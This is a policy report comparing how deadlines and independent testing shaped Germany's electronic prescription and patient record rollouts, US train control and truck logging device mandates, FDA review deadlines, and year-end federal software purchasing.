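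Basic Tutorials reported that submitted prescriptions passed 30,000 in June 2022 and that Gematik expected all of them to be billed by the end of July, ahead of schedule. Gematik later announced that the programme had met its quality targets, and it set a limited start for 1 September.

Objections from data protection authorities then interrupted the regional rollout twice. The doctors' association in Schleswig-Holstein pulled out in August 2022, after the state's data protection authority objected to sending prescription codes to patients by email. Westphalia-Lippe paused in November, after the federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, rejected a planned method of collecting prescriptions with a health card because he considered it insecure. Counting billed prescriptions could not have revealed either problem, because insurers also pay for prescriptions sent insecurely. The duty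 to use the system took effect in January 2024, two years after the original date. Müller's *Grenzenlos Gesund* also gives 2024 as the starting year.

### A record for everyone

Insurers had offered patients an electronic record since 2021, but few people wanted one. From 15 January 2025, under the government's new version, the "ePA für alle" (patient record for all), insurers would create a record for everyone who did not object, and doctors would have to fill it. A security flaw could then expose over 70 million people, rather than only those who had asked for a record.

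In May 2024 the Deutscher Ärztetag (2024), the doctors' national assembly, voted 159 to 5 to warn that this date did not leave enough time for an adequate field trial. It added that the ministry and Gematik planned to fix some of the record's known defects only in later versions, or not at all.

Gematik had commissioned outside reviews of the design, including one from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a public research body. Deutscher Bundestag's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei der elektronischen Patientenakte „ePA für alle“* (2025) contains the Left party's questions about that review and the government's answers. The questions quote the reviewers as rating hostile governments highly relevant, but then, after consulting Gematik, classing attacks by them as "not relevant". The government replied that the review had excluded only the resources of foreign states, and that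 no standard hardware or software would have passed if it had included them. That is a fair practical point, but it means that Gematik helped decide which attackers the review of its own design would leave out.

### What the researchers showed

Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich, two security specialists who had both testified to the Bundestag as experts, presented their findings on 27 December 2024 at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association. Their slides, Kastl and Tschirsich's *«Konnte bisher noch nie gehackt werden»*, take their title from the boast that nobody had ever hacked the system. The attack, as heise online's *38C3* describes it, combined several weaknesses:

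1. They obtained the identity card of a medical practice. Used card terminals were on sale in classified adverts, sometimes with the card included, and the card issuers' web portals were also open to attack. This took hours or days.
2. With a practice's card and equipment they could enter the health network as if they were that practice.
3. They faked the presence of a patient's health card. The system did not use the card's cryptographic identity to check that it was genuine, and the new version no longer asked for the patient's PIN.
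4. They could repeat the third step for any insured person.

The last two steps made the attack much more serious. Access through one practice normally exposed about 1,000 to 1,500 records. At that rate, an attacker would have had to break into at least 47,000 practices to reach 70 million people, but with forged cards one practice was enough. The researchers also showed that anyone could order a stranger's health card by telephone in 10 to 20 minutes.

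Outside researchers had warned Gematik about part of this in late August 2024, and it had judged the attack unlikely. Gematik rated risks by probability and potential harm, and it assumed that criminals would struggle to get a practice card and that the access logs would deter dishonest doctors. Gematik, the data protection commissioner and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) then spent four months discussing mainly how likely the attack was and whether the existing safeguards worked. In mid-December the researchers showed Gematik a new way to get a practice card, so the assumption behind the low rating no longer held.

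The government maintained that the specification had no gap, since the attack required illegal access to the network. This is a weak defence, because security tests are meant to show what people who break the law can do.

The episode shows that outside researchers can add to official testing. Unlike the American laboratories that tested health records, Kastl and Tschirsich followed no published script. They combined faults in card issuing, second-hand equipment and software, which separate reviews could easily have considered outside their scope. Gematik deserves some credit for publishing its specifications, which helps outsiders find faults. But a government can't schedule this kind of test or rely on it. The researchers chose their own target, and the warning in August changed little until they could demonstrate the attack. In an open letter published by the Humanistische Union, a civil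 rights group, 28 patient, consumer, medical and digital associations asked for independent security checks and legal protection for researchers. They also welcomed the discovery of the flaws before the launch.

### The pilot and the conditions for a launch

The ministry called the problem "theoretical" and kept the January date for a pilot, according to heise online's *Security flaws in e-patient files*. The ministry said the BSI and the data protection commissioner also supported the record's security standards. The commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, told heise online that she had warned early of a high risk and urged immediate action.

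On 15 January 2025 the insurers began creating records across the country, as the law required. But only about 300 practices, pharmacies and hospitals in Hamburg, Franconia and North Rhine-Westphalia, all on a list approved by Gematik, could open them. The list protected the pilot well by making a stolen card from any other practice useless, but it could not protect a system meant for 160,000 sites. The pilot therefore tested whether the software worked in daily use, while Gematik was still building the security measures for the full system.

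The government set two conditions for the nationwide start. The record had to perform well in the model regions, and Gematik had to complete further security measures agreed with the BSI. Neither condition included a number, unlike the requirement of 30,000 prescriptions. The BSI would reassess the measures, but the ministry and Gematik would make the decision. Gematik has to consult the BSI and the data protection commissioner on its specifications, but it does not need their agreement.

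The start of the electronic patient record was delayed from mid-February to April. Test sites were reporting faults, and the electronic medication plan was moved to 2026, according to PTA IN LOVE's *ePA*. Junge Welt's *Ärzte fordern mehr Zeit für E-Akte* (2025) reported that in late February four regional doctors' associations complained that the pilot was still not fully running after five weeks and asked the minister to extend the timetable.

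In April the minister, Karl Lauterbach, asked Gematik by letter to open the record nationwide on 29 April, according to heise online's *Electronic patient record comes nationwide from April 29*. Use would be voluntary for practices until 1 October. Lauterbach said Gematik had closed the gap and a mass attack was technically no longer possible. In heise online's *Despite security concerns*, Kastl and Tschirsich said the announced updates could not make up for the flaws in the architecture.

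The researchers got around the new safeguard after it had been in live use for a day. To prove that a patient was present, Gematik had required personal details that only the card or the insurer held. By 30 April the researchers had obtained those details through a certificate that insurers issue for patients who have forgotten their cards, and Gematik closed that route at once. Tschirsich said that the key was "still under the doormat", according to heise online's *E-patient file*. Lauterbach now said that such attacks were to be expected in an early phase.

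The security gate therefore worked in January, when it kept almost every practice out of the records, but it looks much weaker in April. The ministry accepted a fix before the people who had found the original flaw could test it against the live system, and they broke the fix immediately. The open letter had asked for a test environment and published source code to allow this kind of testing.

### Who could move the dates, and what it cost

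| | Electronic prescriptions | Patient record |
|---|---|---|
| What people tested | All four steps, from the doctor to the insurer's payment | Daily use at about 300 sites; security, through commissioned reviews and outside researchers |
| Who judged the result | Gematik and its shareholders | The ministry and Gematik, after advice from the BSI |
| Who moved the date | The ministry, by letter | The ministry, by announcement and letter |
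| Length of the delay | Two years | 15 weeks to open the record nationwide, and over eight months until use became compulsory |
| Main cost of delay | Two more years of paper prescriptions | Finished records that most doctors could not open |

The German ministry stopped the electronic prescription launch with a letter, whereas Congress had to pass a law to give American railways more time to adopt automatic braking. The German arrangement makes it easy to delay a launch when a test fails, but it leaves the decision to politicians who want the launch to go ahead.

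Nobody seems to have measured the harm done by either delay. While electronic prescriptions were delayed, doctors could still write paper ones, so patients got their drugs. The delay to the patient record probably did less harm than Lauterbach's argument implies. He said that people die in Germany every day from medication errors that the record should help to prevent, but a new record starts almost empty and fills with each visit, so the first 15 weeks would probably have prevented few of those errors. The insurers complained most strongly. AOK-Bundesverband's *Reimann zur Verlängerung der Pilotphase für die elektronische Patientenakte* (2025) called the longer pilot and the voluntary start unambitious, arguing that the insurers had done their part on time.

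### The record in late 2026

A year after use became compulsory, more than 159,000 of the 160,000 connected sites had worked with the electronic patient record, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakten füllen sich* (2026). About 73 million of the 74.5 million people with statutory insurance had one. The health ministry could not tell sites that use the record daily from those that had opened it once as a test. Gematik reports a lower share for doctors' practices, with 82,000 of 98,500 (83 per cent) currently taking part. The law provides for penalties, but the ministry had no figures on them.

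Staff now upload three million documents a week and open more than 35 million medication lists. There is less information about how accurate the records are. On 1 December 2026 the federation of consumer advice centres reported that patients keep finding incomplete or apparently wrong entries in their records, and it asked for a quick way to correct them, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026). Its evidence came from people who answered a public appeal, so it can't show how common the errors are.

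Parliament also added an exception to the duty for cases in which seeing certain health data could harm the patient or someone else. In April 2026, the DGPPN, the German psychiatrists' society, still declined to give a general recommendation to use the record.

The system's reliability has also drawn complaints. On 25 November 2026 a fault at Bitmarck, which operates part of the system, disrupted access to the records of patients at several insurers, including the large DAK, according to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *ePA-Störung*. Two weeks earlier Sibylle Steiner, a board member of the national association of statutory health insurance physicians, had called for a more stable network before any expansion, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Steiner* (2026) reported.

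The security dispute has also continued. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, Kastl said that the record had gone live without adequate protection and that the problems with proving identity persisted, according to heise online's *39C3*. Kelber, who rejected the health-card method for prescriptions in 2022 and has since left office, wants to replace the present design with federated data storage, heise online's *Kritik an elektronischer Patientenakte* (2026) reported. In November 2026, the BSI called the cyber threat higher than ever and warned that state-backed groups were making more use of AI tools. Shortly afterward, Kelber (2026) returned to the limit on the Fraunhofer review, asking whether the government could still treat attacks by states as irrelevant to the records of 73 million people.

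## US train control and truck logging devices

The US Congress set a deadline for railways to install automatic train braking and later extended it. The deadline for American truckers to adopt electronic logbooks was not extended. A federal regulator had to certify every railway's braking system, while the makers of truck logging devices certified their own products.

### Automatic braking after Chatsworth

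On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver who was texting ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles. The train hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required "positive train control" by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

Positive train control uses a computer in the locomotive to track the train's position and speed and to receive signals and speed limits by radio. If the driver does not slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes. *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, says the system should prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It can't prevent accidents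 caused by a car stopped on a level crossing or a broken rail.

In 1969 the board investigated its first crash that train control could have prevented. It put the technology on its list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990, according to NARP, a rail passengers' group. So railways had decades to adopt train control voluntarily, and most did not.

Such a system needs tests on real track, because the computer has to know how quickly each train can stop. To slow from speed *v* to speed *u* at a steady braking rate *a*, a train needs a distance of

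d = (v² − u²) / 2a

Suppose a passenger train is travelling at 78 mph (34.9 metres per second) towards a curve with a 30 mph limit (13.4 metres per second), and its brakes can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. It must start braking about 1,040 metres before the curve. If the software overestimates the braking rate as 0.7, it starts braking at 740 metres, and the train enters the curve at nearly 50 mph. If the software underestimates the rate, trains brake earlier than necessary and run late.

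### Six steps to a certificate

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, had to approve a system before a railway could rely on it. The process went roughly like this, though some steps overlapped:

1. The railway submitted an implementation plan, which stated which lines it would equip, with what system and in what order.
2. FRA reviewed the design. It could issue a "type approval", which other railways buying the same design could reuse.
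3. After laboratory tests, the railway asked for permission to run field tests, and described each test and the precautions it would take.
4. With further permission, the railway ran the system on ordinary trains in regular service on part of its network. FRA calls this a revenue service demonstration, and it is a pilot.
5. The railway submitted a safety plan. This listed the hazards, how the system dealt with each one, the test results, and the arrangements for training and maintenance.
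6. FRA reviewed the safety plan and certified the system, often with conditions.

FRA certification is a somewhat looser test requirement than it first appears, because railways and their suppliers ran the tests and FRA judged the evidence. From 2015 the law also let FRA allow a railway to phase in the system before it was certified. Still, FRA was an outside body that could refuse certification, and it saw how the system behaved in traffic, whereas the laboratories that tested electronic health records never saw them in use. Railways must also report to FRA how often a certified system fails to start, cuts out or malfunctions.

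### From 2015 to 2020

The first deadline for positive train control failed. Railways had to develop much of the technology, secure radio frequencies, put up thousands of antennas and make their locomotives work on other companies' tracks. NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) praised a demonstration project at Metrolink, whose train had crashed at Chatsworth, but doubted that the rest of the country would finish on time. That autumn, several large freight railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals in January rather than break the law.

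On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline for train control, a new act moved it to 31 December 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met six criteria, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A railway had to have installed all its hardware, acquired its radio spectrum and trained its staff. It also had to submit a new schedule, promise in writing to keep to it, and have the train control system running, or at least in demonstration, on some of its lines. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and the largest freight railways had to have reached that stage on most of the lines the law covered.

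Making a demonstration one of the conditions for an extension was clever, because it gave late railways a reason to begin testing early. FRA softened this condition by letting some commuter railways qualify with field tests. Late in 2018, according to the safety magazine ISHN, five railways had installed less than 95 per cent of their hardware and were at risk of not meeting even the criteria for an extension. By the end of that year only four railways had finished, and the others asked for more time.

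On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles and that the agency had certified every host railway's system. The law covered 41 railways: seven large freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter lines and five others, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*.

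Most of the five-year delay came from developing and installing the equipment rather than testing it, and the railways would have been late even if they had not needed certification. The certification requirement mattered because it prevented late railways from saving time by skipping their demonstrations. On HealthCare.gov, by contrast, late building work reduced the time available for testing.

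The deadline may still have put some pressure on the regulator. GAO warned before the deadline that FRA's few specialists would face a rush of safety plans to review. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the last reviews were as thorough as the first.

### Deaths during the extensions

Between the original deadline and the final one, at least three fatal crashes occurred that investigators said train control could have prevented.

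| Crash | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Panhandle, Texas, June 2016 | A freight train passed a red signal and hit another head-on | 3 |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | An Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph | 3 |
| Cayce, South Carolina, February 2018 | A misaligned switch sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train | 2 |

These eight deaths are the most direct measure of the harm done by the extensions, but the NTSB counted 29 deaths in 22 preventable accidents between the 2008 act and September 2018, in a statement reprinted by Metroforensics (2018). Most of those people died before the end of 2015, including another eight in an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia that May, so even a railway that met the original deadline exactly might not have saved them.

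Some of the eight deaths had causes besides delay. The DuPont train was the first passenger service on a rebuilt line. The NTSB found that the state's transport department had started the service without ensuring that its safety certification was complete, so a second check before launch failed there. At Cayce, the freight company had switched off the signals to install train control equipment. Installing a safety system creates its own risks, and a tighter deadline would have meant more of this work going on at the same time.

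Congress also might not have saved these people by refusing to move the date. If the railways had carried out their threat, passengers would have switched to cars, which are much more dangerous per mile. The realistic alternative was a shorter extension, or earlier milestones with penalties.

The toll averages 1.6 deaths a year over the five years. A small number is unsurprising, since FRA estimated when it wrote its rules in 2010 that train control would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. But a single crash like Chatsworth during the extensions would have made the toll much higher, and nobody could rule one out.

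### Truck logs that vendors vouched for

Truck drivers in the United States may usually drive at most 11 hours before taking a long rest. For decades they recorded their hours on paper, and the logs were so easy to falsify that truckers called them comic books. In 2012 Congress ordered the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the trucking regulator, to require electronic logging devices. These connect to the engine and automatically record when the truck is moving. The driver logs in and enters other work and rest by hand.

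FMCSA's final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), set a compliance date of 18 December 2017. Carriers that already used an older type of recorder had until December 2019. The rule lets drivers annotate their records, but nobody may relabel driving time as rest or change the original record.

FMCSA expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. In its main estimate, yearly benefits were $3.0 billion and costs were $1.8 billion, but $2.4 billion of the benefits came from reduced paperwork, so the safety benefits alone did not cover the costs. A supporting study had compared trucks with and without similar recorders before the mandate, when carriers bought them by choice. The only commenter who agreed with its findings was a company that sold the devices, and 21 others criticised it. Carriers that volunteer to have their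 hours recorded probably don't plan to break the limits, so the study could not show what would happen when every carrier had to use a device.

According to FMCSA, a vendor that wanted to sell a logging device had to fill in a form on the agency's website and declare that it had sufficiently tested each model and version. The vendor made this declaration under penalty of perjury, but no one checked it before FMCSA added the device to the public registry from which every carrier had to choose. *Vetting of ELDs*, in Commercial Carrier Journal, reports that when the registry held its first five suppliers, neither the agency nor any independent body had tested their products.

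Overdrive's *FMCSA standing up vetting process for ELD certifications* reported the Ohio Trucking Association's objection that carriers would bear the risk if they picked a bad device from the government's list. The 2015 rule added protection for vendors instead, by requiring FMCSA to follow a formal procedure before removing their products. This made removal slow, although registering a device was easy.

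### How carriers falsified the electronic logs

Tampering with electronic logs often involves the vendor. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports three practices that the agency alleged in November 2026. Some vendors ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was moving. Some uploaded falsified logs during a roadside inspection. Others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 mph. Inflating the speed hides driving time, which is what the rules limit. A 1,000-mile trip at 65 mph takes 15.4 hours, well over the limit, but a log showing 130 mph records only 7.7 hours.

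Carriers can also cheat without the vendor's help by inventing a second driver. In December 2022 a truck run by Triton Logistics hit the back of a bus in Virginia, and three people died. FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements* reported that the NTSB blamed the driver's fatigue and found that fake logs had contributed. When a Triton driver's hours ran out, he could log in under another name and keep driving. FMCSA fined the company $36,170, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine.

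In another case, the NTSB found that a driver had been on duty for almost 48 hours before he fell asleep and killed five people in Terrell, Texas. In November 2025, FMCSA revoked the device his employer had used. In July 2026, it revoked a second device from the same vendor, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *ELD registry cleanup*.

It is harder to tell how much harm tampering does overall. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports an analysis by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors, which found that fleets cited for tampering had a 56 per cent higher rate of reportable crashes. Companies that falsify logs probably also skimp on brakes and training, so tampering probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

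Accurate logs may not have made the roads safer. In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Operations Management*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers broke the hours rules less often after the mandate, but crashes did not fall. Drivers at small carriers seem to have made up lost time by speeding.

### Revocations and the new vetting

FMCSA removed few devices for years, and then a great many:

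| Period | Devices revoked |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 |
| 2025 | 38 |
| January to early July 2026 | 52 |
| August 2026 | 15 |
| 12 November 2026 | 121, plus 12 that vendors withdrew |

The first two figures come from FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) and *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). The third is the Commercial Carrier Journal's running total of 90 since January 2025 minus the 38. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA* (2026) covers the August notice. The figures total at least 226 revocations since the start of 2025, more than half of them on one day. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) counted 62 new entries on the revoked list in 2025, which probably differs from the other counts because it included devices that vendors withdrew themselves.

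The jump reflects a change in enforcement at least as much as a change in the devices. A low number in 2024 may only mean that FMCSA was not looking very hard. The count is also imperfect because FMCSA sometimes reinstates a device after the vendor fixes it, and one product can appear under many names. In *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, Wilkens (2026) writes that researchers at a freight industry association think dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms. If so, a carrier that replaces a revoked device may be buying the same software again. Carriers have up to 60 days to replace a revoked device, and they pay for the new one whether or not they cheated.

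In 2022 the agency gave the public 60 days to comment on whether it should set up a certification process, in a notice that also covered the removal of bad devices (FMCSA, 2022). It acted on 1 December 2025. According to CDLLife (2025), staff now check a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and device images, compare the application with lists of active and revoked products, and then sort the applications. The comparison matters because the old system let revoked devices register again, as Transport Topics reported in *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*.

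These steps would catch a banned vendor that reapplies under its own name. None of the published steps involves putting the device in a truck. There may be unpublished ones, since Overdrive's *FMCSA official reveals bolstered vetting of ELD providers on the way* reports that an FMCSA official had said the agency would withhold details to avoid giving manufacturers "the playbook". Withholding details is a sensible lesson to draw from schemes with published test scripts, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the vetting. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) still listed stronger vetting under "what's next", and in November vendors were still certifying their own devices.

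### Why the comparison isn't clean

Both mandates had deadlines. Train control, which required an outside check, was finished five years late with certified systems. Truck logging devices had no such check and met their deadline, but the regulator was still removing devices from its registry nine years later. The outside check may not explain the whole difference, because the two industries are very different.

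| | Train control | Truck logging devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the system before use | FRA | The vendor |
| Date | 2015, moved to 2018 and then 2020 | 2017, or 2019 for older recorders |
| Number to oversee | 41 railways | Hundreds of models, about three million drivers |
| Approximate cost | $240,000 per route mile | $340 per driver per year |

The cost figures are rough. The first is the industry's total of about $14 billion divided by the route miles, and the second is FMCSA's forecast of yearly device costs divided by the number of drivers. But they explain why a regulator can spend months on each railway but not on each logging device. Certification also costs small vendors more per truck. If an independent test cost $50,000, a vendor with 500 trucks would pay $100 per truck, and one with 100,000 trucks would pay 50 cents.

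The users' motives differ even more. A railway wants to avoid collisions and gains nothing from a system that only appears able to brake its trains. Some truck carriers want a logging device that allows false logs, because these let them deliver sooner. Before the mandate, such carriers kept false paper logs and bought no device. Afterwards they had to buy one, which created a market for devices that could be used to cheat. Health records vendors faced a similar situation when a miscount helped their customers collect payments.

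An independent test before sale would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would identify devices that can't record or transmit data properly. It might also reveal a hidden editing function if the testers examined the vendor's servers as well as the device in the cab, but a vendor could add one after passing the test. It would not prevent the use of an invented co-driver, which works even on a device that meets every specification.

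Canada is a closer comparison because it requires the same kind of device and has a government-approved body test each one, as Heavy Duty Trucking notes. No device had passed when Canada's rule took effect in June 2021, so officials put off enforcement for at least a year. That delay was much shorter than the one testing caused on the railways. Comparing tampering in Canadian and American fleets would show more about the value of independent tests than any comparison with trains.

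The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, now wants the United States to follow Canada in requiring independent certification of logging devices. Its November 2026 plan makes six recommendations, and the group thinks FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations. Certification would take longer, and hundreds of devices are already in use.

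## Measured effects of deadlines and quotas: drug reviews, year-end software buying and coding

Comparing many similar decisions within one organisation, some made under time pressure and some not, gives a cleaner test than comparing railways with trucking. Researchers have done this for drug approvals, US government purchases and the output of programmers at one company. None of these involved a mandate to adopt technology, so the results apply to such mandates only where the pressure works in a similar way.

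### The FDA's review clock

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first send the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and effective. For decades the FDA had no time limit for its reviews, and critics complained that it was slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to finish nine out of ten reviews by a target date. For "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, the target is six months after the application. For standard drugs it was twelve months at first, and ten after a reform in 1997.

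No law requires the FDA to meet the target, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The pressure comes from the fees, because the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its goals. A late review can no longer help the agency meet its goal, so reviewers have more reason to hurry with an application that is nearly due than with one that is overdue.

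If reviewers respond to deadlines, approvals should bunch just before the target date. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting. Under the six-month target for priority drugs, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the Act, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

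Standard drugs provide the better test because their target changed. The peak was in the twelfth month under the twelve-month target and in the tenth month under the ten-month target, and it is hard to think of anything but the target that would have moved it by two months. However, the drop after the tenth month was less sharp, and the difference between the tenth month and the eleventh and twelfth was not statistically significant.

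### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first published on this question with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They compared drugs approved in the two months before the target date with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before the date had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. FDA officials challenged the data in a letter to the journal, and the three researchers published a correction.

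The 2012 paper covers a longer period and has more useful estimates. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and they had more safety alerts. Their manufacturers were also somewhat more likely to stop selling one of the dosage forms, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

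Withdrawals are rare, so the absolute difference is smaller than a ratio of 6.9 may suggest. If 2 in 100 other drugs leave the market for safety reasons, about 12 in 100 last-minute drugs do. The estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error implies a plausible range for the ratio from about 1.5 to 32.

Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the year, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a reviewer take longer. A drug with clean results may be approved early, while reviewers argue over a drug with worrying liver tests until the target date arrives. Drugs approved just before the date could then have more problems because they were difficult cases, even if the deadline did not weaken their review. But the most difficult drugs probably miss the date, which puts them in the comparison group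 and makes last-minute approvals look better than they should.

The researchers suggest that the harm arises at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the drug's label, including its dose and warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff reported rushing to finish labels. Rushed labelling would explain boxed warnings well, since a hurried reviewer might leave out a warning that the agency has to add later. Drugs reviewed under the Act were also less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. The evidence that last-minute approvals in particular skipped this step was weaker, and significant in only one of two models.

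FDA staff, by contrast, found that how close a drug's approval came to its target date predicted neither a safety withdrawal nor a new boxed warning, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. The team, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), published the study as *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. It covered 219 new drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn over safety concerns and 30 had received a new boxed warning. Priority review and a boxed warning at approval were each associated with more than three times the odds of a new boxed warning.

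The two groups studied many of the same drugs. The FDA team followed them for longer but left out the first five years of the review clock, when reviewers had the least practice working to it. Its sample also included so few withdrawals that the team could easily have missed even a threefold difference in risk. One team member, Clark Nardinelli, had also written the 2008 letter, so the FDA's side of the dispute is not an independent replication. The bunching of approvals is well established, but the loss of safety is still disputed and its size is almost unknown.

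Patients also gained from faster reviews. The average decision time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News, though the extra staff must have contributed as well as the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

The FDA's target limits the time for judging evidence. It does not shorten the human trials, which typically take five to ten years, and no doctor has to prescribe the drug afterwards. The dispute is therefore most relevant to certifiers and regulators who work to a date, such as the few specialists at the Federal Railroad Administration who had to review a rush of safety plans before 2020, and has little bearing on vendors that cut their own tests short.

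### December approvals

Regulators also hurry when no official deadline applies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December had 15 per cent of the American approvals and 21 per cent of the others, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month.

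No regulator in the study had a formal quota for the calendar year, and the FDA counts its approvals by a fiscal year that ends in September. Cohen, Gurun and Li think that officials want to finish pending work before a natural break. The timing of approvals around holidays supports this idea. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and they rise before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe.

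Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. American drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar gap. With full controls, the December result is firm in Europe but only borderline in the United States, and the reverse is true of the month-end result. The December gap was wider in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until that month.

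Cohen and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. In the American data, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely patients used each drug.
- Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year. However, December drugs were no more novel than others.
- Companies might time risky applications so that they come due in December. But drugs whose target date fell in December had no more adverse reports than the rest, which suggests that the actual date of approval matters and the planned one does not.

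The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports per drug, by the 20 per cent excess and by the 7.6 per cent of reports that involve a death:

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400

This treats every report as a harm caused by the drug, although doctors and patients report suspected harms, and assumes that haste explains the whole excess. But many real harms go unreported. The researchers also concede that if regulators are normally too strict, laxer reviews could benefit patients overall, though they see no good reason to be lax only in December.

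Their result complicates any comparison between a deadline and no deadline, because a regulator without a legal deadline may still rush at predictable times. So abolishing the deadline would not guarantee calm reviews. They propose capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, and holding back drugs approved in a busy period for a second look, for example in early January. Both remedies would also suit a certifier facing a mandate.

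### Software bought in the last week of September

Most American federal agencies lose any discretionary money they have not committed by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) examined how this affects purchases. GAO had concluded in 1998 that procurement reforms had probably reduced wasteful year-end spending, but it lacked complete figures on quarterly spending.

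Liebman and Mahoney studied 14.6 million purchases made from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7 per cent of the year's money in its last week, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. They spent 12.3 per cent of the year's information technology money in that week.

The explanation is that an agency does not know in October whether it will face an emergency in June, so it keeps money in reserve. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve or lose it. Suppose an agency has $10 million left in late September, and its best remaining project is worth 60 cents for each dollar spent. The agency would still fund the project, at a loss to the country of $4 million, because money returned to the Treasury is worth nothing to the agency.

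To see whether the late purchases were worse, the researchers looked at 686 major IT projects worth $130 billion. The government scored each project by combining the judgment of the agency's chief information officer with data on cost and timeliness. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score, and the difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for other project features.

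The year-end rush could lower quality in two ways. Agencies may be buying low-priority projects, or the same number of contracting staff may have less time for each contract. Only the second resembles a cut in testing, and Liebman and Mahoney's model allows for both. The score measures how well a project was run and whether it kept to its budget and schedule, not how thoroughly the software was tested.

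Congress lets the Justice Department carry unused IT money over to the next year. The department's IT spending rose much less at the end of the year than its other spending or other agencies' IT spending, and the quality of its IT projects did not drop. The difference in quality is statistically significant, but Liebman and Mahoney caution that it rests on one agency and a small number of contracts.

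They also used their model to estimate what other agencies would gain from the same freedom. If Congress let agencies keep all their unused money and did not cut the next budget in response, an agency could achieve as much with 87 cents as it now does with a dollar. Letting agencies keep the money for three extra months would bring almost three quarters of that gain, because even a short extension lets them avoid the worst purchases. These model estimates depend on Congress not cutting later budgets. If it took a dollar off the next budget for every dollar saved, agencies would have no reason to save.

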